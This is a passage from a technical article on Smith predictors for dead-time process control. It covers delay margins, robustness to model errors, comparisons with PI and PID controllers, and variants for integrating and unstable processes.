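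The formula fails because L has three crossover frequencies, at about 0.80, 4.82 and 5.52. The phase margin is the smallest phase shift that the loop can tolerate at any of them, and here it comes from the lowest crossover. At the highest, the loop can tolerate a shift of 150 degrees. But extra dead time shifts the phase more at higher frequencies, and at 5.52 a delay of only 0.48 uses up that allowance. An engineer therefore has to divide the available phase by the frequency at every crossover and take the smallest result, for errors in both directions.

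Grimholt and Skogestad credit Palmor with showing in 1980 that a Smith predictor with a very aggressive primary controller keeps good gain and phase margins while its delay margin becomes arbitrarily small. Mirkin explains why by analysing the same loop function. As τc approaches zero, L approaches exp(-s)/(1 − exp(-s)), which has magnitude 1 whenever cos ω = 1/2, at π/3, 5π/3, 7π/3 and so on. The gain margin stays at or above 2 and the phase margin at or above 60 degrees, but the crossovers extend to ever higher frequencies, where an ever smaller delay uses up the available phase.

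*Robust design of Smith predictor for a delay margin* (Venkatesh and Rao, 2012) recommends measuring a Smith predictor's robustness by its delay margin.

### Sudden drops as the tuning tightens

The delay margin also drops abruptly as τc decreases. In Mirkin's analysis, translated to the running example, the drop occurs at a τc of about 0.335. Just above that value, the loop tolerates a dead time up to 1.40 longer than modelled, or shorter by any amount. Just below it, the limits are 0.67 longer and 0.56 shorter. The gain and phase margins hardly change between the two settings.

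The number of crossovers increases as the loop gets faster. The size of L falls below 1 after the first crossover, then rises to a second peak near a frequency of 5.1. At a τc of 0.335, this peak reaches 1 and two new crossovers appear, at more than six times the frequency of the first. In still faster loops, further peaks reach 1 and the delay margin drops again.

The predictor creates these peaks. For a wave whose period equals the dead time, the model outputs with and without the delay are the same, so the predictor adds nothing to the measurement. The primary controller then acts on the raw, late measurement with a gain that suits a process without dead time. The peak in L lies at a slightly lower frequency than that of this wave.

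Grimholt and Skogestad found similar drops in delay margin after optimising Smith predictors for four processes. They described each design by its peak sensitivity, the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency, and by a companion peak that is usually no larger. For a pure dead-time process, the delay margin dropped when the peak sensitivity passed 1.63. For processes with time constants of 1, 8 and 20 times the dead time, it dropped at 1.80, 1.82 and 1.84. But with PI and PID controllers, the delay margin changed fairly smoothly with the peak sensitivity. They concluded that a Smith predictor tuned beyond the drop is unusable in practice.

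Grimholt and Skogestad discuss Ingimundarson and Hägglund's precaution of keeping L below 1 at all frequencies above the first crossover. The loop then becomes unstable only if the dead time is too long, as with PID control. In the example, this requires a τc above 0.335. Grimholt and Skogestad warn that if the second peak is only just below 1, a slightly higher process gain than expected brings back the extra crossovers. Allowing for a 10% gain error raises the minimum τc to about 0.36.

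### Designs that fail with an infinitesimal error

With some designs, the loop is stable if the model is perfect but unstable with any dead-time error, however small. Engineers say such a design lacks "practical stability".

The condition for avoiding this follows from the small-gain test. For a dead-time error Δθ, the relative error reaches its maximum of 2 at the frequency π/Δθ. As Δθ shrinks, that frequency rises without limit. If H settles at some constant size at high frequency, M therefore has a size of twice that constant there, no matter how small Δθ is. Keeping M below 1 requires

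|H(iω)| < 1/2 as ω becomes very large

If the limit is above 1/2, an arbitrarily small error can always make M equal −1 at some high frequency, because the factor exp(-iω·θ) takes every phase as the frequency rises.

With a PI controller on a first-order process, H falls to zero at high frequency and the condition holds automatically. Derivative action can violate it. In an example from *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL*, the manual of a MATLAB package, the process without its dead time is 1/(s + 1) and the primary controller is s/2 + 2, a proportional gain of 2 plus a derivative gain of 0.5. The designed closed loop is

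H = (0.5s + 2)/(1.5s + 3)

Its size is 2/3 for slow waves and falls to 1/3 for fast ones. Since 1/3 is below 1/2, the design has practical stability. The full stability equation, with θr for the real dead time and θm for the modelled one, is

1.5s + 3 + (0.5s + 2)·(exp(-s·θr) − exp(-s·θm)) = 0

The manual's program maps the stable region on a grid. For each of 201 dead times between 0 and 8 and 451 mismatches between −8 and 10, it finds the root with the largest real part, and the boundary runs where that real part is zero. *Example 2.12* in the Python package tdcpy sets up the same equation. *On the geometry of stability regions of Smith predictors*, by Morărescu, Niculescu and Gu, avoids the grid by starting from the frequencies at which a root can have zero real part and tracing the boundary curves from there. The small-gain test is quick to do by hand. H is above 1/2 only at frequencies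 below about 2.4, and any dead-time error smaller than about 1.23 is safe, whatever the dead time.

If the derivative gain rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the loop is still stable with a perfect model, with a single root at −1.2. But H now levels off at 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, so M reaches a size of 1.2. If the dead time is 1 and the model's value for it is off by 0.01, the loop oscillates at a frequency of about 314, and the oscillation grows by roughly 20% in every dead time. A more accurate model doesn't make the loop stable. With an error of 0.001, the oscillation grows at the same rate, but at a frequency of about 3,140.

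Real valves can't follow such fast signals, and engineers normally filter derivative action, so in a real plant H falls to zero at high enough frequencies. This removes the sensitivity to infinitesimal errors, but a small error may still make the loop fail if the filter acts only at very high frequencies.

Resonance causes a different kind of extreme sensitivity. In *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties*, Hajdu and Insperger (2014) studied an oscillator with no damping, like a frictionless pendulum. They found that the slightest overestimate of the parameter that sets its natural frequency shrinks the set of stabilising controller gains to a tiny region next to zero, while a slight underestimate does no harm. Errors in the dead time mattered less.

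Wafi's theorem excludes this process because it isn't stable on its own. Adding slight damping, about 3.5% of the amount needed to prevent oscillation, made the process meet the theorem's conditions and removed the sensitivity to infinitesimal errors. But the tolerance remained narrow, and the stable region shrank drastically as the overestimate grew from 10% to 12%. The frequency-by-frequency test explains the narrow tolerance. Near a sharp resonance, a small error in the natural frequency causes a large relative error in the model, and H may not be small there.

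### Checking a design

The engineer should start with the dead-time error because it determines how fast the loop can be. If the flow in the 40-metre brine line slows by 15%, the dead time rises from 20 to 23.5 seconds, an error of 18% of the modelled dead time. Allowing another 14% for the disagreement between fitting methods brings the total to 32%.

The simple bound then requires a τc of at least 0.32 for stability alone, even if the rest of the model is exact. That value leaves no margin for gain errors and is also below the drop at 0.335. Keviczky and Bányász recommend a closed-loop time constant no shorter than the dead time, although in their calculations a dead-time error of up to 20% reduced robustness by less than 10% whenever τc was at least half the dead time. For the brine line, a reasonable starting τc is twice the expected error, or about 0.65 (13 seconds). With a dead-time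 error of 0.32 and a gain error of +20% together, |M| then stays below 0.48. The slower setting gives up some of the speed that made the predictor attractive, which affects the comparison with a PID controller.

The last step is simulation, which must cover dead times both longer and shorter than the model's. Grimholt and Skogestad simulated the fast example with errors of +0.40 and −0.45 and saw oscillations in both cases. Testing only the largest expected errors isn't enough, because the loop can be stable at those errors but unstable at smaller ones. With a τc of 0.3, for example, the loop settles when the dead-time error is 1 but not when it is 0.65.

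The runs also have to be long. At an error of 0.65, the oscillation grows by only about 6% per cycle and takes more than 13 dead times to double, so in a short simulation it could easily be mistaken for a slow but stable response. The simulation should store and replay past values to reproduce the dead time exactly. Many engineers instead replace the dead time with a ratio of polynomials called a Padé approximation, but Wafi cautions that the approximate loop may have different stability limits from the real one.

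The limits above assume a constant error. If the flow changes while the loop is running, the engineer should also vary the dead time during the simulation.

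## Deciding between a Smith predictor and a PI or PID controller

With the model errors expected on the 40-metre brine line, a sensible closed-loop time constant was about 0.65 dead times, more than twice the 0.3 of the original design. At that speed, a PID controller may do as well as a Smith predictor, and it doesn't need a model running beside the plant. Engineers who have compared the two disagree about which is better, largely because they measured different things.

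### Comparing at equal robustness

Most of these comparisons score a controller by its integrated absolute error (IAE), the total area between the measurement y and the set point r after a step change:

IAE = ∫ |y(t) − r(t)| dt

A lower score is better. An error of 1 that lasts for one dead time θ and then decays with time constant τc adds up to θ + τc. The running example has a dead time of 1 and a τc of 0.3, so its score for a set-point step is 1.3, the same as the earlier figure for a load step.

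The best PI controller that Grimholt and Skogestad found for the same process scores 2.08 for a set-point step, which makes the predictor look 38% better. But an engineer can improve almost any controller's score, up to a point, by making it more aggressive and less robust. Peak sensitivity, Ms, puts a number on that loss. With L for the loop function,

Ms = the largest value of |1/(1 + L(iω))| over all frequencies ω

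The inverse of the peak sensitivity, 1/Ms, is the shortest distance from the Nyquist curve of the loop transfer function L to −1, the point of instability. A peak sensitivity of 1.6 guarantees a gain margin of at least 2.7 and a phase margin of at least 36 degrees.

The PI controller in this comparison has a peak sensitivity of 1.59, and the predictor has 1.81. Slowing the predictor to a τc of 0.69 lowers its peak sensitivity to 1.59, but raises its score to 1.69 and halves its advantage over the PI controller to 19%. Grimholt (2018), in *Optimal tuning of PID controllers*, complains that most publications on tuning rules ignore this trade-off and report only performance, usually for set-point changes.

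### Four processes at the same peak sensitivity

Grimholt and Skogestad optimised a PI controller, a PID controller and a Smith predictor at many levels of peak sensitivity for the four processes already mentioned, which have time constants of 0, 1, 8 and 20 times the dead time. The process gain and dead time were both 1, and the predictor's primary controller was a PI controller.

The score was an average of two IAEs, one for a load step and one for a step disturbance at the output, which causes the same error as a set-point change. Before averaging, they divided each IAE by what a PI controller tuned for that task alone achieves at a peak sensitivity of 1.59. The text of the paper gives these improvements over the optimal PI controller at a peak sensitivity of 1.69:

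| Time constant ÷ dead time | Smith predictor | PID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | none |
| 1 | 23% | 27% |
| 8 | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | −8% | 35% |

Derivative action doesn't help with a pure dead time, so the optimal PID controller is a PI controller, and the Smith predictor performs better. Its advantage shrinks to 2% when the tuning is very robust, with a peak sensitivity of 1.1. PID performs better on the other three processes. Grimholt and Skogestad consider the comparison fair because derivative action adds about as much complexity as a predictor, and they recommend that engineers forget the Smith predictor.

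The average doesn't show how differently the predictor performs on the two tasks. The paper's table gives the separate IAEs for PI and the predictor, at a peak sensitivity of 1.59:

| Time constant ÷ dead time | Output step, PI | Output step, predictor | Load step, PI | Load step, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 1.69 | 2.04 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 2.04 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
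| 20 | 3.67 | 2.34 | 0.61 | 1.12 |

In that table, the predictor's combined score is 10%, 18% and 12% better than PI's on the first three processes and 8% worse on the last. But on the slowest process, the predictor reduces the output-step error by 36% and increases the load-step error by 84%. An engineer who tested only set-point changes would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested only load disturbances.

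Some of the predictor's lead on output steps comes from using the same PI settings for both load disturbances and set-point changes. On slow processes, settings that suit load disturbances are poor for set-point changes. A PI controller tuned only for the output step scores 2.17 on both slow processes, instead of 3.10 and 3.67. A predictor that cancels the lag scores 1.69 on both at the same peak sensitivity, which is still about 22% lower.

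### Comparisons that favour the predictor more

In *Performance comparison between PID and dead-time compensating controllers*, Ingimundarson and Hägglund (2002) also held robustness equal but tested only load steps, because these usually matter more in process plants. They set the predictor's τc to 0.34 dead times, just slow enough to avoid the drop in delay margin described earlier. This gave an IAE of 1.34 dead times for a process gain of 1, regardless of the time constant.

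*Dead-Time Compensation and Performance Monitoring in Process Control* (Ingimundarson, 2003) reprints the full results. PI outperformed the predictor when the time constant exceeded five dead times. The predictor's largest advantage over PI, at least 25%, came when the time constant and dead time were about equal. PID outperformed the predictor when the time constant was longer than the dead time, and did about as well when it was shorter.

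These results agree fairly well with Grimholt and Skogestad's, but Ingimundarson and Hägglund started from PI, the usual controller in process plants. They found that replacing it with a predictor brings a substantial gain over a wide range of time constants. They note that a 1995 textbook by Marlin recommended predictors only when the dead time exceeds 70% of the sum of dead time and time constant, but in their results the advantage over PI begins below that threshold.

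In their 1986 paper on internal model control, Rivera and colleagues made a comparison even more favourable to the predictor, comparing PID with the best performance a predictor could theoretically achieve. Achieving that performance requires infinite controller gain, with the vanishing delay margin described earlier.

da Silva, Flesch and Normey-Rico (2020), in *Controlling industrial dead-time systems*, compared PID with a filtered Smith predictor, a variant that recovers faster from load disturbances. With cautious settings, the two performed almost identically, even when the dead time was five times the time constant. With fast settings and an accurate model, the predictor pulled ahead. In one example with a dead time of 2 seconds, both controllers had a peak sensitivity of 2 and the predictor's score was 37% lower. The score left out the error that no controller could have avoided, which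 makes the percentage larger than it would be for the full IAE.

The delay margin in that example was 3.87 seconds for the PID controller and 0.52 seconds for the predictor. Comparing the two at equal peak sensitivity is therefore still biased towards the predictor when the dead time is uncertain. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the choice depends more on the quality of the model than on the length of the dead time.

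They also compared PID with model predictive control in an experiment on an electric shower with a dead time of 8 seconds. Model predictive control can reproduce the filtered predictor's responses as long as the heater stays within its power limits. Cautious versions had similar scores, 108 for PID and 115 for the predictive controller. A more aggressive predictive controller scored 107, but its delay margin was about 2 seconds, compared with 12 for PID.

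Holene (2013) tested 14 processes in a master's thesis, *Performance and Robustness of Smith Predictor Control and Comparison with PID Control*. The predictor was slightly better on second-order processes and worse on first-order ones, and even moderately tuned predictors tended to become unstable when the dead time varied. The thesis isn't fully independent support for Grimholt and Skogestad, because Grimholt thanks Holene for helping to validate the work.

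All these scores are based on IAE, which doesn't account for how hard the controller works the valve. Ingimundarson reports that PID's good results on slow processes often came with strong amplification of sensor noise. Larsson and Hägglund, in *Comparison Between Robust PID and Predictive PI Controllers*, therefore limited noise amplification as well as peak sensitivity, and required the robustness limits to hold for dead-time errors of up to 10%. They compared PID with predictive PI, a simplified Smith predictor with three settings, on 82 processes. Most scores were within 10% of each other, and PID did significantly better on some processes, including the integrating ones.

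### Ease of tuning

A PID controller achieves these results only with good settings. Ingimundarson and Hägglund doubted that an engineer could find them by hand, because small changes in the three settings can abruptly violate the robustness limit. A predictor's settings have a clearer meaning, and once the model is in place, the engineer only has to choose τc.

Grimholt and Skogestad reject the claim that the predictor is easier to tune. They say a simple rule comes close to the optimum, and it uses the same three numbers as the predictor's model:

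Kc = τ/(1.5·k·θ), Ti = the smaller of τ and 6θ, Td = θ/3

These values are for a PID controller with a PI stage followed by a derivative stage. To convert them to the PID formula given earlier, the engineer calculates f = 1 + Td/Ti, multiplies Kc and Ti by f, and divides Td by f. For the 40-metre brine line, this gives a gain of 0.89, an integral time of 26.7 seconds and a derivative time of 5 seconds.

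The predictor also needs more maintenance. Ingimundarson counts five parameters for a predictor with a first-order model and a PI controller, compared with three for a PID controller. If a PID loop's performance deteriorates, an engineer can retune it by trial and error, without a new model.

In practice, though, most PID controllers in the process industry are poorly tuned, and many have never been tuned at all, according to Grimholt. Replacing one of these with a carefully modelled predictor may well bring a large improvement, but the engineer should first check how much of that improvement retuning the old controller would achieve.

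### Two demonstrations without equal robustness

In MathWorks' example, the Smith predictor follows a set-point change much faster than a PI controller and doesn't overshoot, while the PI controller takes about 600 seconds to settle. The published settings imply a peak sensitivity of about 1.67 for the PI controller and 1.86 for the predictor, so the PI controller is tuned more conservatively. At equal robustness, the predictor would probably still perform better, but by a smaller margin. The example doesn't include a PID controller.

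Control Global's *Face-off* (2025), a trade-press article by the control engineers Peter Morgan and Greg McMillan, comes out against the predictor. They simulated a process with an effective dead time of 30 seconds and a time constant of 200, and report the IAE in seconds for a step of size 1:

| Controller | Load step | Set-point step |
|---|---|---|
| Smith predictor, unrealistically high gain | 30 | 30 |
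| Smith predictor, practical gain | 55 | 58 |
| PI | 22 | 75 |
| PI with dead-time compensation | 17 | 70 |
| PID with dead-time compensation | 6.7 | 38 to 49 |

The predictor again does better than PI on set-point changes and worse on load disturbances. Its load score also matches the formula θ + τc, since a controller gain of 8 gives a τc of 200/8, or 25 seconds. On a process this slow, no setting of the original predictor can bring the load score below 30.

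The size of PID's lead is harder to interpret because Morgan and McMillan didn't compare the controllers at equal robustness. When they changed the modelled dead time by 50% on this process, the compensated PID controller became less stable than the predictor, so part of its lead probably came from tighter tuning. On a process dominated by dead time, the two scored about the same, and the predictor was more sensitive to errors in the modelled dead time.

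The winning controller is a modified PID controller that delays a signal inside its integral action by the process dead time, much as predictive PI does, so it also relies on a dead-time estimate. Morgan and McMillan prefer it partly because it is simpler to set up. They add that with a Smith predictor, the standard operator display shows the controller's feedback signal instead of the real measurement, which can lead to mistakes.

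### A rule for choosing

For a process with a gain of 1 and a time constant of up to six dead times, a PID controller tuned by Grimholt and Skogestad's rule scores about 1.5 dead times on both set-point and load steps. A predictor that cancels the lag scores θ + τc on both, where θ is the dead time, so it does better than the PID controller only if τc is less than θ/2. Since τc should be about twice the expected error in the dead time, the engineer has to know the dead time to within roughly 25% for the predictor to do better.

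- If the time constant is more than about five dead times and the loop mainly has to reject load disturbances, use PI or PID. A more accurate model won't make the original predictor competitive.
- If the time constant is shorter but the dead time is uncertain by 25% or more, use PID.
- If the time constant is shorter and the dead time is known to within about 10%, a predictor can score about 1.2 dead times instead of 1.5. This is worth considering when speed matters, especially for frequent set-point changes.
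- If the loop mainly follows set points and the process is slow, compare the predictor with a PID controller tuned for set-point changes, because settings chosen for load disturbances will make PID look worse than it is.

If sensor noise rules out derivative action, the alternative to a Smith predictor is a PI controller. When the dead time and time constant are about equal, the predictor performs about 20% better than PI but moves the valve more aggressively. In Grimholt and Skogestad's table, the predictor's primary controller has a gain of 1.37, compared with 0.54 for the PI controller.

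For the brine line, a predictor with a τc of 0.65 scores 1.65. PID is the better choice because it scores 1.5 and stays stable even if the dead time more than doubles. A flow meter could change that. Ingimundarson and Hägglund point out that a predictor can use a measured dead time directly, and here the controller could calculate it from the flow speed. Only the 14% disagreement between fitting methods would then remain, and a τc of 0.28 would reduce the score to 1.28, about 15% better than PID. The plant's owner would have to decide whether that improvement justifies buying a flow meter and maintaining a model.

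## Choosing a variant for processes the original cannot handle

The brine line settles by itself when the valve doesn't move, so the original Smith predictor works there and the engineer only has to decide whether it is worth the effort. Many processes don't settle by themselves. A storage tank keeps filling as long as more flows in than out, and the temperature of a chemical reactor that generates its own heat may run away. On such processes the original predictor leaves a permanent error or fails outright, however accurate its model is.

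Both faults come from w(t) = y(t) − m(t − θ), the measurement minus the delayed model output. The feedback signal is w(t) + m(t). The valve signal drives both the process and the model, so if the model is accurate, moving the valve cannot change w. Only disturbances and differences between the starting conditions of the process and the model affect it.

Suppose a primary controller with integral action has brought the feedback signal to the set point r. Then m(t) = r − w(t), and the same was true one dead time earlier. The real measurement is w(t) + m(t − θ), which gives

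y(t) = r + w(t) − w(t − θ)

The measurement therefore reaches the set point only if w stops changing. On the brine line, a constant load moves w to a new constant value, so the last two terms cancel and the error disappears.

### A permanent offset under constant load

An integrating process is one whose output keeps drifting under a constant input. An example is a storage tank that a valve feeds through a long pipe and a pump drains at a fixed rate. Opening the valve one more notch raises the level by 1 centimetre per minute, so the gain k is 1, and the dead time is 5 minutes. Rain then adds another 0.2 centimetres per minute.

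The model doesn't include rain, so w climbs by 0.2 centimetres per minute for as long as the rain lasts. Over one dead time it climbs by 1 centimetre, and the level settles 1 centimetre above the set point. For a load equivalent to q notches of the valve, the offset is

offset = k·θ·q

Integral action can't remove this offset, because the controller receives an error of zero. The controller has closed the valve by 0.2 notches to balance the rain. From the actions still in the pipe, the predictor calculates that the level will fall by 1 centimetre in the next five minutes. The rain will make up that centimetre, but the prediction doesn't include the rain. A proportional controller leaves a further error of q/Kc.

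The most direct remedy is to estimate the load and add its missing contribution to the feedback signal. In the example, the slope of w is 0.2 centimetres per minute, so the computer adds k·θ·q, or 1 centimetre. The feedback signal then equals the level expected five minutes ahead, and the controller brings the real level back to the set point. This method is sensitive to noise, because a slope calculated from a noisy measurement is even noisier, and smoothing it delays the correction.

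In *A modified Smith predictor for a process with an integrator*, Hang, Wang and Yang also use a load estimator. They designed it so that the calculation doesn't involve a closed loop with dead time, which allows a better response to load disturbances. Their scheme extends to double integrators, such as a mass positioned by an applied force.

Another approach gives load disturbances their own controller. If the model is accurate, w stays at zero during a set-point change, so a second controller that acts only on w does nothing. The engineer can tune it for load disturbances without altering the set-point response. Åström, Hang and Lim (1994), in *A new Smith predictor for controlling a process with an integrator*, proposed a predictor that separates the two responses this way. They report that the separation simplifies design and tuning, and that their controller outperformed earlier ones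 in simulations of a typical process.

A third option, which Mirkin describes, is Keiji Watanabe and Masami Itō's modification, which lets the undelayed model differ from the real process without its dead time. For the tank, the engineer can use k/s − k·θ instead of k/s. The predictor's correction is then zero whenever the valve has not moved for one dead time, so the rain leaves no offset. But when the valve opens, the altered model's output first moves the wrong way, which limits the controller. With proportional control, the gain has to stay below 1/(k·θ), so a long dead time again forces a slow loop.

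Whichever variant the engineer chooses, the computer shouldn't simulate the tank indefinitely. While the rain lasts, the simulated level sinks without limit, and the computer eventually must subtract one huge number from another to get a small one. For an integrating process, m(t) − m(t − θ) is k times the sum of the valve actions over the last dead time, which the computer can calculate directly.

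### Deviations that grow by themselves

In an open-loop unstable process, deviations grow when nothing corrects them. A reactor behaves this way if extra heat speeds up a reaction that gives off heat. The simplest such process is exp(-s)/(s − 1), which has a dead time of 1. An uncorrected deviation in this process grows by a factor of 2.72 per unit of time.

If the process starts 0.01 away from the model, the difference w(t) is 0.01·exp(t), and the controller cannot change it. The controller drives the simulated output in the opposite direction until it cancels w(t) in the feedback signal. The two don't cancel in the real measurement because the simulated output appears there one dead time late. This leaves a deviation of w(t) − w(t − 1), or 63% of w(t). After 5 time units the deviation is 0.94 and still growing, but the controller's feedback signal does not contain the growing part.

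A simulation will not show this growing term if the process and the model start at the same point and no disturbance occurs, because w then stays at exactly zero and the set-point response looks perfect. In Mirkin's equations, the term appears in the response to a load disturbance, and no choice of primary controller removes it.

### The state predictor

The cure is to start the prediction from the latest measurement every time, instead of letting a simulation run on from its own past values. This requires the state of the process without its dead time. For a single tank, the state is one concentration. For a reactor it may include several temperatures and concentrations. If x is the state, a linear process follows

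dx/dt = A·x(t) + B·u(t − θ)

where A describes how the state changes by itself and B how the valve affects it. For a process with several state variables, A and B are matrices. For a first-order process they are ordinary numbers. The predicted state one dead time ahead is

x̂(t + θ) = exp(A·θ)·x(t) + ∫ exp(A·(t − r))·B·u(r) dr, with r running from t − θ to t

The first term is the measured state, carried forward by one dead time as if the valve had no effect. The integral adds the actions the controller has sent that have not yet reached the process. An action sent at time r arrives at r + θ, and its effect then grows or fades for a time t − r before the predicted moment, so its weight is exp(A·(t − r)).

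The controller multiplies the prediction by a gain, K, which the engineer chooses as if there were no dead time:

u(t) = K·x̂(t + θ)

For exp(-s)/(s − 1), A and B are both 1, and a gain of −2 turns the growth rate of +1 into a decay rate of −1. Suppose the measured deviation is 0.1 and no actions are in transit. The prediction is 2.72 × 0.1, or 0.272, so the controller sends −0.544. When that action arrives, the deviation has grown to 0.272, so the action is the size a controller would have used without dead time.

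A digital controller can predict the state without evaluating an integral. At every sample, it copies the measured state and applies the model once for each stored control action, starting with the oldest. The result is the prediction. At the next sample, it discards this calculation and starts again from the new measurement.

With an accurate model, the characteristic roots are those of the loop without dead time, so there are only as many as the process has state variables. The method is therefore called finite spectrum assignment, a name that Mirkin traces to a 1979 paper by Andrzej Manitius and Andrzej Olbrot, although similar controllers date back to the late 1960s. A closely related method, called reduction, uses the variable

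z(t) = x(t) + ∫ exp(A·(t − θ − r))·B·u(r) dr

over the same interval. This is the predicted state multiplied by exp(−A·θ). Differentiating it gives dz/dt = A·z + exp(−A·θ)·B·u(t), an equation with no delay in it, and the engineer can design a controller for z by any standard method.

Mirkin also justifies this structure without relying on the idea of prediction. The full state of a process with dead time includes the actions still in the pipe, and the controller has a record of these because it sent them. Ordinary state feedback uses every part of the state. If the engineer uses it to change only the behaviour of the process itself, not the pipe, the result is the state predictor.

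Often the sensors measure only part of the state. The engineer then adds an observer (the state estimator described earlier) and predicts from its estimate. Watanabe and Itō's modification instead changes the undelayed model. For exp(-s)/(s − 1), it replaces 1/(s − 1) with 0.37/(s − 1), where 0.37 is exp(−1). The controller now has to drive the simulated output 2.72 times as far to cancel w in the feedback signal. One dead time later, w has grown 2.72 times, so the two cancel in the real measurement as well. Mirkin notes that the observer-based predictor and Watanabe and Itō's scheme are identical if the scheme's primary controller contains an observer, although engineers regarded them as different for some time.

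### The cost of predicting an unstable process

The prediction multiplies every error in the measured state by the factor by which a deviation grows during one dead time. With a growth rate of 1, that factor is 2.7 for a dead time of 1, 7.4 for 2 and 20 for 3. In a real plant, sensor noise and model errors therefore limit the dead time that the state predictor can handle, although in theory it can stabilise a process with any known dead time.

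An engineer should therefore check whether a simpler controller is enough. For the process exp(-s·θ)/(s − 1), Mirkin shows that a PI controller can stabilise it only if the dead time θ is below 1, and a controller with proportional and derivative action only if θ is below 2. Dead time is measured here in units of the time an uncontrolled deviation takes to grow by a factor of 2.72.

Approximating the integral by a sum of past actions can itself make the loop unstable. Voros and Varszegi (2018) applied finite spectrum assignment to vehicle steering and warned that calculating the integral while the controller is running can harm stability. Toledo-Zucco, Gouaisbaut and Chapput (2025), in *Reduced-order Smith predictor for state feedback control with guaranteed stability*, cite an earlier comparison in which even the most accurate approximations could fail, while the least accurate could keep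 the loop stable.

The example with a gain of −2 shows how this happens. The controller is unstable by itself, with roots near 0.07 ± 4.93i, and only the feedback through the process stabilizes it. A sum over equally spaced past actions gives the same result for this slow oscillation as for a much faster one with the same values at those points. The fast oscillation therefore grows too, but the process hardly responds to it, so the feedback can't stop it. Making the spacing finer only moves the oscillation to a higher frequency. A low-pass filter removes it. A digital controller also avoids it if the valve position stays constant between samples and the model is exact for such stepwise inputs.

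Toledo-Zucco and colleagues instead approximate the contents of the pipe. They treat past actions as a pattern that travels along the pipe, and describe it by its height at N equally spaced points, joined by straight lines. This turns the integral into a small set of differential equations with N variables. The engineer then runs a numerical test, which uses standard software to solve a matrix inequality. If the test succeeds, the controller stabilises the real process with its exact dead time.

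Toledo-Zucco and colleagues simulated the method on three unstable processes. Their published matrices imply that an uncorrected deviation grows about 2.7, 2.8 and 7 times in one dead time. For the first process, exp(-s)/(s − 1), two points were enough to guarantee stability and ten gave almost the ideal response. The second has three state variables and came close to the ideal response with four points. The third is a chemical reactor, where they used four to six points and got smaller oscillations than with an earlier modified Smith predictor. All three simulations assume that the controller measures the full state and has the exact dead time. The researchers leave the effect of model errors to future work, which is a large gap given the sevenfold growth in the reactor.

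Pyrkin and Kalinin (2025), in *Modified Smith Predictor for Unstable Linear Systems* (in Russian), keep Smith's running simulation and avoid the integral. Their controller adds a correction term to the simulation, calculated from present and earlier states, and periodically resets one of its internal variables to zero. A hidden variable can still grow between resets, but Pyrkin and Kalinin prove that its peaks shrink from one reset to the next, so that the whole loop settles, if the interval between resets is long enough and the correction is strong enough. The proof also requires an exact model and a known, constant dead time. They test the controller only on a simulated process with two state variables. With a dead time of 1, a deviation in that process grows by just 37% before a correction can arrive, so the test provides little evidence about strongly unstable processes.

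### Vehicle steering and learned controllers

All these predictors assume a linear process, in which the effect of an action doesn't depend on the present state. Steering a car is nonlinear because the direction a steering movement takes the car depends on where the car is already pointing. The car's position also accumulates the effects of all earlier movements, so a simulated car drifts away from the real one and doesn't return to it.

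Festl and Stolz (2025), in *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control*, avoid this problem by using the fact that the shape of a turn doesn't depend on where the driver makes it. Their controller simulates a car with the same steering commands as the real one and calculates how far the simulated car has moved and turned over the last dead time. It then rotates this movement to match the real car's heading and adds it to the measured position. The prediction is correct if the simulated car makes the same turn as the real one, even if its position and heading differ.

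Festl and Stolz tested the method in simulation with three existing steering controllers. The car drove at 11.1 metres per second through a right-hand bend and then a left-hand one. The effective dead time was about 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels 4.4 metres. The simulated car had tyre slip, which the predictor's model leaves out. They set the predictor to dead times of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. With the correct value of 0.4 seconds, the car followed the path far better than without compensation, and better than with 0.2 seconds, but not as well as a car without dead time.

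They also set the distance between the axles 10% too short in the predictor and let the car accelerate from 5.5 to 12.5 metres per second. The tracking error rose only slightly, but the steering angle oscillated at high speed. As with the fast Smith predictors described earlier, the controlled quantity can stay close to its target even when the control loop is close to instability.

Learned controllers pose a related problem, because engineers cannot retune a neural network by adjusting a gain. Wafi trained the network mentioned earlier on a simulated process with a gain of 3.8, a time constant of 156 seconds and no dead time. The network's inputs were the measurement, the error and the accumulated error. Its reward was 10 when the error was at most 0.1, and fell as the error grew. Training it with dead time would have required a history of past actions as another input, which would have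 made the learning problem larger.

Wafi then simulated a process with a valve that tended to stick, and compared the fixed network with a PID controller and a linear state-feedback controller at dead times from 5 to 300 seconds. Without a predictor, the network worked for dead times up to about 20 seconds, an eighth of the time constant, and got worse beyond that. The conventional controllers also deteriorated, and diverged at 300 seconds.

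Wafi also tested the controllers on an unstable process with the same time constant, which the network had not been trained on. Inside a Smith predictor, the network and the conventional controllers tracked the set point about equally well at the dead times shown. This result is weaker than it looks because the predictor has the original structure, so any difference between process and model should grow without the controller being able to correct it, as described above. With this time constant, the difference takes 156 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.72. Wafi says that runs of finite length don't establish stability for the unstable process. The simulations, which come from a 2024 conference paper, support the narrower claim that a predictor can extend the useful range of a controller trained without dead time.

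### An uncertain model

If the process settles by itself but the model is unreliable, the engineer can leave the primary controller alone and filter the surprise. This variant is the filtered Smith predictor, and MathWorks uses the structure in its example. The feedback signal becomes

F·w + m

where F is a low-pass filter, for example 1/(τf·s + 1), which passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. Since a dead-time error causes its largest relative errors at high frequencies, this removes the most dangerous part of the signal. F has to pass constant signals unchanged, or a constant disturbance would leave an offset.

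The filter enters the earlier stability test as one more factor:

|F(iω)|·|H(iω)|·|ε(iω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

For a first-order H with closed-loop time constant τc, the filter raises the simple bound on the dead-time error from τc to τc + τf. In the running example, a τc of 0.3 and a τf of 0.35 allow an error of 0.65. Without the filter, allowing the same error under this bound would require a τc of 0.65.

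The filter does not affect the response to set-point changes as long as the model is accurate, because the prediction error it filters is then zero. It does slow the recovery from disturbances, raising the integrated absolute error (IAE) for a load step or an output step from θ + τc to θ + τc + τf, or from 1.3 to 1.65. The IAE for a set-point step stays at 1.3, whereas slowing the whole controller would raise it to 1.65 too. A well-tuned PID controller has an IAE of about 1.5 for both set-point and disturbance steps, so the filtered predictor makes most sense for a loop that mainly follows set points.

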